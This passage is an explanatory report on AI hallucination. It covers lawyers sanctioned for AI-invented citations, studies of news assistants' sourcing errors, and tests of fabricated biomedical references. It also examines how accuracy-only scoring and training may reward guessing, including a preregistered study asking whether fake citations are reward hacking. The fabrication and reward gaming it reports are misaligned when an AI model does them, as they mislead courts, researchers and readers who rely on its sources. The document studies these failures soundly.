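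On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief in a dispute over the advance payment of legal costs. Five days later the defendants pointed out that the brief contained fabricated citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not checked the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and submitted a corrected brief.

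The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the claim that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with those of the organisations they serve. Will found no such claim in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

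The edit turned an invented quotation into an invented paraphrase, which is harder to catch. A reader can search an opinion for a quoted sentence and find within seconds that it is missing. A paraphrase has no exact wording to search for, so the reader has to understand the opinion well enough to judge that it does not support the claim.

The defendants' lawyers objected again. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side had not discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will rejected the complaint, because opposing lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations.

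In July, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not punish them. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. The firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm because of those safeguards.

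A federal court in Oregon had taken a similar view in December 2025, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill AI, the court held that deleting invented cases while keeping the legal claims that relied on them was not a correction, and called it a cover-up. The payments ordered in the case came to more than $110,000, the largest total in Vaquill AI's October count for a US case involving a lawyer.

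### Legal research tools that search real cases

The lawyers in *Mata* used a general chatbot that wrote cases from patterns learnt in training. Companies that sell legal databases offer tools that first search real documents and then place the results in the model's context window. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, should make a model much less likely to invent a case, because it has real ones to cite.

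Retrieval does not ensure that the model describes those cases correctly. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading legal research tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which cites their 2025 article. They counted false statements of law and real cases that did not support the claim, as well as invented authorities, so the range is not a rate of invented cases and can't be compared directly with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Legal research tools have also changed considerably since the tests.

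Court decisions show that errors persist with such tools but not how often they occur. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer had admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold with the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted suppliers. Vaquill AI found that the database named a tool in only 117 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. Roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 named ChatGPT or another GPT model. Nobody can tell from these counts which is safer without knowing how many lawyers use each tool.

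### News

Answering questions about news is closer to summarising, because AI assistants can search the web and can often open an article and copy a quotation from it. In a study published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to summarise 100 news stories. Journalists with relevant expertise found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors.

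The BBC also checked the quotations that the assistants attributed to its articles. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of these quotations had altered wording or did not appear in the cited article. This figure does not show how many quotations the assistants invented, because it includes quotations with altered wording and would also include genuine quotations credited to the wrong BBC article.

Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, led a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common serious problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated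 information, affected 20%.

None of these percentages is a fabrication rate. An accurate answer with a missing link could count as a sourcing problem, and an answer that was correct a month earlier could count as inaccurate.

Gemini raised the averages considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. The gap was wider for sourcing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the others, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

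ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds for the BBC's own questions. These results are more than a year old, and the companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants. At the time, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

These studies cover assistants that quote published news, but publishers can also use models to write articles, which may then quote people who do not exist. In June 2026 an employee of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts within two months. None of them had ever worked there, and the employee attributed the names to AI. The EFF could spot the error at once because it knows its own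 staff, but an ordinary reader would have seen a common name, a real organisation and a plausible opinion.

### Biomedical references

There is less to verify in a reference than in a quotation, because it is enough to check that the work exists and that the listed authors, journal and year are correct. Software can do most of this automatically, so researchers can test models on thousands of references.

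Topaz, Zhang and colleagues published a test of this kind in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it in full, including an identifier that links to the paper. The 26 models came from eight developers and had no web search. The researchers had previously identified 50 of the removed references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real.

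A program searched for each title in four indexes of published work, and the researchers reviewed possible matches by hand. They sorted 24,518 responses into four groups:

| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Fabricated: no indexed paper has the title | 55.4% |
| Verifiable: the title is real and an identifier leads to the paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match: the title is real but no identifier leads to the paper | 12.0% |
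| Declined to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The overall rate depends on which models the researchers chose, which ranged from small open-weight models to the leading commercial ones. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated 98.4% of the time and never produced a verifiable reference. The five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did supply one, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined in fewer than 3% of responses and fabricated in 13.0%. Opus therefore fabricated less often than Sonnet across all requests, but more often when it supplied a reference.

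Opus's refusals are still useful to someone writing a paper because they lead to a proper search, while a fabricated reference may go straight into the manuscript.

Many of the references to real papers also contained errors. Among verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%. Opus 4.6, the best model, gave a fully correct reference in 54.6% of its responses.

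An invented co-author, like a changed word in a quotation, is easy to miss because the title is real and the link leads to the right paper. Few readers would then compare the names. The error denies real researchers credit for their work, but it does not mislead anyone about whether the evidence exists.

Wrong identifiers are easier to notice, but only if the reader looks them up. One model gave the exact title of a study on fatty tissue and heart disease with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Another gave a real title about immunotherapy with the identifier of an economics paper.

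Topaz and colleagues also checked whether models were repeating false references already in the literature, and found that they rarely were. For the 50 passages published with a fabricated reference, the models' titles bore little resemblance to those of the published fakes, and only 0.1% of identifiers matched. Each model usually made up new references, so checking against a list of known fakes would catch very few of them.

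Several features of the test may have raised the rates. The prompts demanded a complete reference, and the models could not look anything up. The 50 passages with fabricated references may also have been unusually difficult. If no real paper makes the claim in a passage, asking for the missing reference is like asking an absent-fact question, and the model should decline. The main results combine these passages with the rest, so they do not show how much this affected the rates.

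However, the test was lenient in that it did not check whether a real paper supported the passage. A model could get full marks for a perfect reference to a study that contradicted the passage.

The choice of index also matters, because a real work missing from the index looks invented. An early version of *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a study of legal citations, used an incomplete index, which made it appear that models had hallucinated 13% to 21% of their citations. When the researchers checked all 54 citations flagged for one system, every one was a real statute article. Topaz and colleagues were better protected against this error because they used four large indexes, which recovered 548 real works from outside biomedicine, but they may still have counted a few genuine references as fabricated.

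### False references and quotations in print

Fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors. In an earlier audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, the same team flagged thousands of suspected fabrications, many with identifiers that led to unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI, contained several quotations that ChatGPT and Claude had invented or credited to the wrong source. Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and was working with editors to correct later editions, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026). Readers would have had to find each original to check the quotations, and a simple web search would not have exposed a misattributed one.

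### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Charlotin's 2,334 cases cannot show how often AI tools invent legal material, because a case enters the database only at the end of a chain of events. Someone must use a model, the model must fabricate something, the user must fail to remove it, and a court must notice and write about it. The number of recorded incidents is roughly:

incidents = *U* × *f* × *m* × *d*

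Here *U* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *f* is the share in which the model fabricates something, *m* is the share of those fabrications that the user misses, and *d* is the share of the missed fabrications that a court detects and discusses.

Very different fabrication rates can produce the same number of recorded incidents. Suppose users miss 10% of fabrications and courts detect 40% of the ones users miss. If people prepare 100,000 filings with AI and the model fabricates in 10% of them, the database will contain 400 incidents. It will also contain 400 if people prepare a million filings and the model fabricates in 1% of them.

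A falling count is just as ambiguous. Charlotin attributes the decline in 2026 to better technology, which would mean a lower *f*. The count would also fall if lawyers became more careful, which would lower *m*, or if courts tired of writing about a familiar problem, which would lower *d* without any improvement in the filings.

A chart of decisions by date can reflect what lawyers and their tools were doing many months earlier. The brief in *Leiske* dates from January 2026, but Will's order to explain it came in July and the penalty in November.

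Some commentators argue that the problem is small by comparing the documented cases with all litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, or one in about 41,000. Clio notes that the true number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher, because some escape notice. The 40 million is also too broad a base for judging AI tools, because it includes every case in which nobody used one.

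The right base would be the number of filings prepared with AI, but this is hard to estimate. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma. By its estimate, AI helped write about one in twenty of the complaints that lawyers filed in Santa Clara County in 2024, and roughly one in three in 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the settings of the detection software. On one sample, changing a single threshold raised the share flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%. The researchers used known hallucination cases to calibrate their estimates, but any figure for *U* is still very uncertain.

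Fields also differ in how often they detect fabrications, so their counts are not comparable. In court, the opposing side benefits from finding a false quotation and often has the legal databases to check. A medical paper has no opposing side, and few readers look up every reference. The large number of legal cases on record may partly reflect better detection rather than a higher error rate among lawyers than researchers.

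Experiments such as the 26-model test avoid these problems because the researchers know how many requests they sent and check every response. But these experiments measure what a model produces before anyone reviews it, and readers need to know how much fabricated material remains in finished documents. Measuring that requires checking a random sample of published work, including documents nobody has complained about. The audit of biomedical papers came close to this for references by searching a known number of papers. A similar audit of court briefs would have to compare every quotation with the full text of the cited decision, and many of those texts are available only through paid databases.

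## Why training and scoring favour an answer over an admission

When Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models for biomedical references, the models declined in fewer than 2% of responses and fabricated in more than half. One explanation, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues for, is that models gain nothing during development by admitting they lack an answer. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper also proves that learning to predict text causes some errors even if the training text has none, but its argument about scoring explains why so many errors survive the later stages of training.

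The first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is a question about the lead author's birthday. DeepSeek-V3 was told to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

### What a guess is worth

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small *p* is. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday, so guessing one scores better on average than answering "I don't know".

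A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs *L* points, the average value of a guess is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*). A guess then has a positive value only if:

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

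With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model scores better by abstaining. The table gives the value of a weak guess and a strong one at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Value of a guess with *p* = 0.3 | Value of a guess with *p* = 0.8 |
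|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The index that Jackson and colleagues use, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Such rules were unusual in 2025. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of the most influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for an abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6, and one that does not help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

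### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply the penalties above to the published percentages.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
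| Average score, penalty of 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |

A leaderboard that ranked the models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. With either penalty for wrong answers, gpt-5-thinking-mini does much better, but both models score below zero, and a model that declined every question would score exactly zero.

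Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Nature's version of the paper, and added a second condition. They told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's share under the same instruction, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

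With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more of every 100 questions, getting about 6 more right and 56 more wrong. If its other answers stayed much the same, about 9% of the new guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. It had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and accuracy-only scoring penalised it for doing so.

### How a test score could shape a model

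Scoring can explain a model's behaviour only if it affects how developers build the model. It does so directly when developers also use the scoring rule as the reward in training. It can also do so indirectly, because developers who compare several versions of a model tend to keep the one with the best results.

To test how selection might work, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers and abstain if they were inconsistent. The table shows the results with and without this check. The wrong-answer column is the accuracy minus the penalised score.

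| Model | Right | Wrong | Average score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models, but one who deducted a point per error would adopt it for all of them. The experiment shows that maximising accuracy conflicts with reducing errors, but it involved no training and doesn't show that any company has rejected such a method for lowering accuracy.

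### Tasks that nearly always include their documents

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about questions of fact, but they note that their argument also covers models that can search. When a search doesn't produce a confident answer, accuracy-only scoring still rewards guessing. The same should be true when a document fails to load.

Suppose a test includes a question about the notice period in a tenant's lease, but the model never receives the lease. The correct answer is sixty days. If half of similar leases have that period, a model that always answers "sixty" earns half a point on average, while one that reports the missing file earns nothing. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −1. Real tests can reward guessing just as much. GPT-5.1 earned points on Asadi and colleagues' microscope questions without receiving the images. Under accuracy-only scoring,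 it would have lost all of those points if it had reported that the images were missing.

A developer can fix this by including some tasks with missing files and marking abstention as the right answer, but these tasks have little influence if they are rare. For example, if 20 of 10,000 document tasks in a training set lack their attachment, a model that detects all 20 gains at most 20 points, or 0.2% of the total. If learning to check for files also makes it wrongly report a missing file in 0.5% of the other tasks, it could lose about 50 points. Training would then favour a model that always assumes the document is there.

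Because missing attachments are rare in training, a model also gets little practice at admitting that it has no document. It learns how to handle a situation by trying replies, and training reinforces the good ones. If the attachment is missing in only 20 of 10,000 examples, the model has few chances to be rewarded for saying "I can't see an attachment", but thousands of chances to practise replies that begin "Under clause" and continue with a rule.

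This account of missing attachments is an inference. Its arithmetic is correct but uses invented numbers, and only developers' records could show how often training tasks lack their files. The share is plausibly low, because people who build training sets would normally repair or delete a task with a broken attachment. The rise in invented information during Claude Sonnet 5's training, especially in tasks with too little information, is also consistent with this account. But Anthropic's review did not vary the reward or the share of such tasks, so it can't show that either caused the rise.

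### What human raters prefer

Post-training often relies on people's preferences as well as answer keys. Raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer confident answers with many sources and don't check them, this process rewards fabrication.

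*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. The second preference could matter when a file is missing, because a user who writes "the attached lease" believes it is attached, and saying that no lease is attached contradicts them.

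The evidence on citations is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from models that could search the web, and found that people tended to choose answers with more citations. The estimated effect was almost as large for citations that were irrelevant to the claim (0.27) as for those that supported it (0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In some of the irrelevant citations, the model had made up a connection between the claim and the source.

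People who asked about scientific literature were more discerning about citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that they clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims, and that the number of citations influenced them less than in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed answers to research questions and found that people preferred a wider variety of sources but fewer citations in total. They also tended to reject answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

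Raters can spot a mismatch of that kind without opening a source. An invented quotation with a consistent reference has no such visible flaw, so these raters might not penalise it. How well human feedback discourages fabrication probably depends on who the raters are and whether they have the time and the documents to check. These results also compare answers that cite more with answers that cite less, so they do not show how often a rater would choose an invented clause over a statement that the lease is missing.

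### A preregistered test with fake citations

If models fabricate because they are rewarded for looking well sourced, then fake citations are an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model, which makes it harder to present a failed prediction as a success.

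Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but little-cited ones, and a third had no correct citation at all. The models were twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three open-weight families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family supplied four checkpoints:

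- a base model, which has only learned to predict text
- a fine-tuned model, which has also learned to imitate example answers
- a preference-trained model, which has also learned from comparisons between answers
- the final release, which for the two Tülu families had also had reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers

Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 responses with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court decisions, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program could not confirm. Naboulsi counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

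On the questions about little-cited sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. The next table shows where the rise occurred across all the questions. Its first column of figures averages the published shares for the three families.

| Checkpoint | Responses with any citation | Odds of fabrication, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 1 |
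| Fine-tuned | 61% | 10.0 |
| Preference-trained | 80% | 17.1 |
| Final release | 80% | 17.0 |

Base models fabricated little, mainly because they seldom cited anything. Most of the increase in fabrication came during fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers and uses no reward. The last stage of training added nothing. Reward hacking therefore cannot directly explain most of the increase, though rewards may have contributed to the smaller rise during preference training. A simpler explanation for the increase during fine-tuning is that the example answers taught the models to provide sources without giving them a way to check that the sources exist.

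Naboulsi's main prediction for the checkpoints also failed. Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise fastest on questions about little-cited sources, where a real answer exists but is hard to recall, making a fake one most likely. It rose about as fast on those questions as on questions about famous sources. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%. The effect still did not appear, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

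That result is evidence against a strategy of inventing sources when real ones are hard to find. It is weaker evidence against a general habit of citing, which would increase fabrication on every kind of question. Naboulsi mentions that possibility but does not count it as evidence, because the interpretation was made after the prediction had failed.

Changing the prompt had the clearest effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, fabrication rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. In the original three base models it fell from 9% to under 1%, because they mostly stopped citing. A fourth base model, added later, was more like the post-trained models, rising from 48% to 72%. When another prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, fabrication was about 45%, so most of the increase came from the request for citations rather than the extra length.

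Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. It had no information about whether the sources existed. It preferred responses from the final OLMo 2 release to those from the base model 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, close to chance, and all but 48 of those 904 pairs were ties. The result shows that a reward for the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It doesn't show that the developers of Tülu or OLMo used such a reward, or that convincing details in a fake reference would increase the reward.

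Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The effects of the prompts could come from obedience, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations on request whether or not it has real ones. Separating obedience from reward hacking would require training copies of one model with different rewards. The fabrication rates are also uncertain. In a check by hand, about a fifth of the citations that the judging model flagged as fabricated were real, and it missed about a fifth of the fabricated ones. Naboulsi did all the checking alone, and the judging model became more likely to flag citations as fabricated partway through the study. The differences between prompts are too large for these errors to explain, but the study covered only open-weight models, so the results may not apply to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

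### Fabrication as a limit of capability

The main alternative explanation is that models fabricate because they can't do better. The usual version of this view is that a model without the right reference produces the most plausible substitute, and that larger models with better search will gradually do this less often. Topaz and colleagues' results give it some support, because the models released in 2026 fabricated references less often than the average for all models tested.

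Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive argument altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, must always produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a statement is true. On their account, rewards can change the style of an answer but cannot teach the model when to abstain. They conclude that reliable abstention needs an outside system that checks claims against a store of facts, and report that such a system prevented every false answer in their experiments.

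The first step of this argument is weak because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, so a model can abstain without stopping. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn such replies as a pattern, but deny that the pattern can track what the model lacks. The SimpleQA results suggest it can, since GPT-5-mini's withheld guesses were right far less often than the answers it chose to give. The success of an outside checker also doesn't rule out improvement by other means.

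Naboulsi also found that a simple classifier could often tell fabricated citations from real ones using the internal activity of the smaller Tülu model as it wrote them. Given one of each from questions it had not seen, the classifier picked out the fabricated citation about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements could not do this at all. The first result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a transformer distinguishes fabricated citations from real ones, though it does not show that the model recognises its own fabrications or could act on the signal.

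Incentives, too, are only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues repeated their SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rule written into each question. The four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Years of accuracy-only scoring may have left them overconfident, or they may be unable to judge accurately enough how likely they are to be right. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

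Some of the disagreement over whether hallucinations are inevitable is about definitions. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, while OpenAI maintains that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Both can be correct, because the proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, including an abstention. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* combines the two views. In its account, basic limits and flawed data set a minimum error rate, and scoring that rewards guesses raises it.

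The ordinary form of the capability view explains little when a document is missing. A larger model may recall more court decisions and medical papers, but it cannot recall a private lease it has never received. It needs to be able to detect that the lease is missing, and it must then report the gap. In Anthropic's test with missing references, Claude Mythos 5 fabricated three times as often as the less capable Mythos Preview. A lack of knowledge can't explain that difference, because neither model had the missing material.

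## Why fabrication rises when text leaves familiar ground

Rewards can explain why a model answers when it has no document, but they don't explain what it writes. One common explanation is drift from the training distribution, which is the range of texts, and their relative frequencies, from which a model learned. On this view, a model is reliable on text that resembles its training data and invents more as it moves away from it. The phrase covers three separate claims:

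- The input is unfamiliar, such as a lease with an unusual structure.
- The fact is rare, such as a birthday that the training text mentions only once.
- The output moves away from the text the model learned from as it grows, because each sentence builds on earlier ones that may be wrong.

A model can face one of these problems without the others. For example, a question about an obscure person's birthday involves a rare fact but has a very familiar form, while a long summary of an ordinary news story involves neither a rare fact nor a strange input.

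### Unfamiliar inputs

Kalai and colleagues list a mismatch between training text and later requests as one cause of error, but one of their examples shows how easily errors can be misattributed to it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question is unusual, and the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. If the two models learned from similar text, the question's unfamiliarity can't be the main cause of the error.

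Models can make more errors on inputs that look familiar than on strange ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk that far, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, Gemini chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

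In a second test, Hu and colleagues described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models often followed the more common association and chose the wrong person, even though they correctly answered a separate question about the decisive fact.

A lease that sets a notice period of 73 days poses the same problem, because it looks like any other lease except for that number. Hu and colleagues did not test contracts, but their results suggest that a model is more likely to misreport 73 as 60 than as 41. Very long inputs are also less familiar than short ones, and the models Roig tested usually fabricated more on them, but those inputs also contained more near-matches.

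### Facts that appear only once

A mathematical proof supports the claim about rare facts. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them, or 20%, are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimate devised by Alan Turing treats this share as the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A base model that imitates the source will therefore write about unseen people roughly 20% of the time. It can't work out their birthdays, and only one date in 365 is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

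The once-seen rate is a share of statements, not people. If the training set mentioned 200 people once and 800 people five times each, it would contain 4,200 statements, and the once-seen rate would be only 4.8%.

Kalai and Vempala proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends it to models that receive questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%, it guarantees:

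error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the once-seen rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The facts are arbitrary. Each correct answer is a random choice from equally likely options, so no pattern links one answer to another.
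- The training text contains no errors.
- The questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The model is a calibrated base model. For birthdays, this means that the total probability it gives to answers it rates above 1 in 364 matches how often those answers occur in the source.

With 1,000 statements, the third term in the formula is about 2.4, so the formula gives no useful minimum for the error rate and the example only illustrates the reasoning. With 100 million statements, 20 million of them seen only once, the third term is about 0.015 and the second is about 0.005, so the error rate must be at least 18% minus *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so this minimum is close to the best possible.

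Calibration is the condition most likely to fail in a finished product. Ordinary pretraining tends to produce calibration, because if *δ* is above zero, scaling the relevant probabilities up or down can reduce the training loss. Post-training can undo this. A model that always abstains makes no errors but is very badly calibrated in this sense, so the theorem doesn't show that a chat assistant must fabricate.

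Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the once-seen rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to only about 50%, because calibration worsened at the same time. The summary "at least as often as facts appear once" is therefore fair only for a well-calibrated model.

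The theorem also assumes that questions come from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover drift. It shows that a base model makes errors even on familiar types of question, because the source contains more facts than the model has seen.

It doesn't apply neatly to the tenant's lease either. A private lease never appears in the training text, but its notice period is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday, which a model would almost always guess wrong. A guess based on similar leases will often be right.

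### Output that builds on itself

During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. If it predicts "thirty" where the passage has "sixty", training adjusts the model, but the next prediction still uses "sixty". When the model writes a reply, a wrong "thirty" stays in the context window, and the model continues from it. Researchers call this difference between training and use "exposure bias", and they call the related problem of early errors leading to more errors "snowballing".

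Snowballing can make errors more common towards the end of a text even if most texts contain none. Suppose each claim has a 2% risk of error until the first error, and a 10% risk after that. In a summary of 20 claims, the average risk rises from 2% for the first claim to about 4.6% for the last, although two thirds of the summaries have no errors.

Errors that follow from an earlier mistake can look normal. For example, a model might wrongly write that a lease ends on thirty days' notice, then tell the tenant to write by 1 June to leave on 1 July. The second statement no longer reflects the lease, but it is normal English, consistent with the first, and still resembles text in the training data.

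*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured where errors occur in summaries. Four models summarised Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the longer summaries were up to 30% of the article's length. The researchers split each summary into small claims, used another model to score how well the article supported each claim, and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. The table averages their published scores for long summaries across the eight article lengths.

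| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Like Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini declined towards the end, but Mistral did not. Llama also declined on research papers and government reports. Longer summaries made the drop worse, but the length of the article made little difference.

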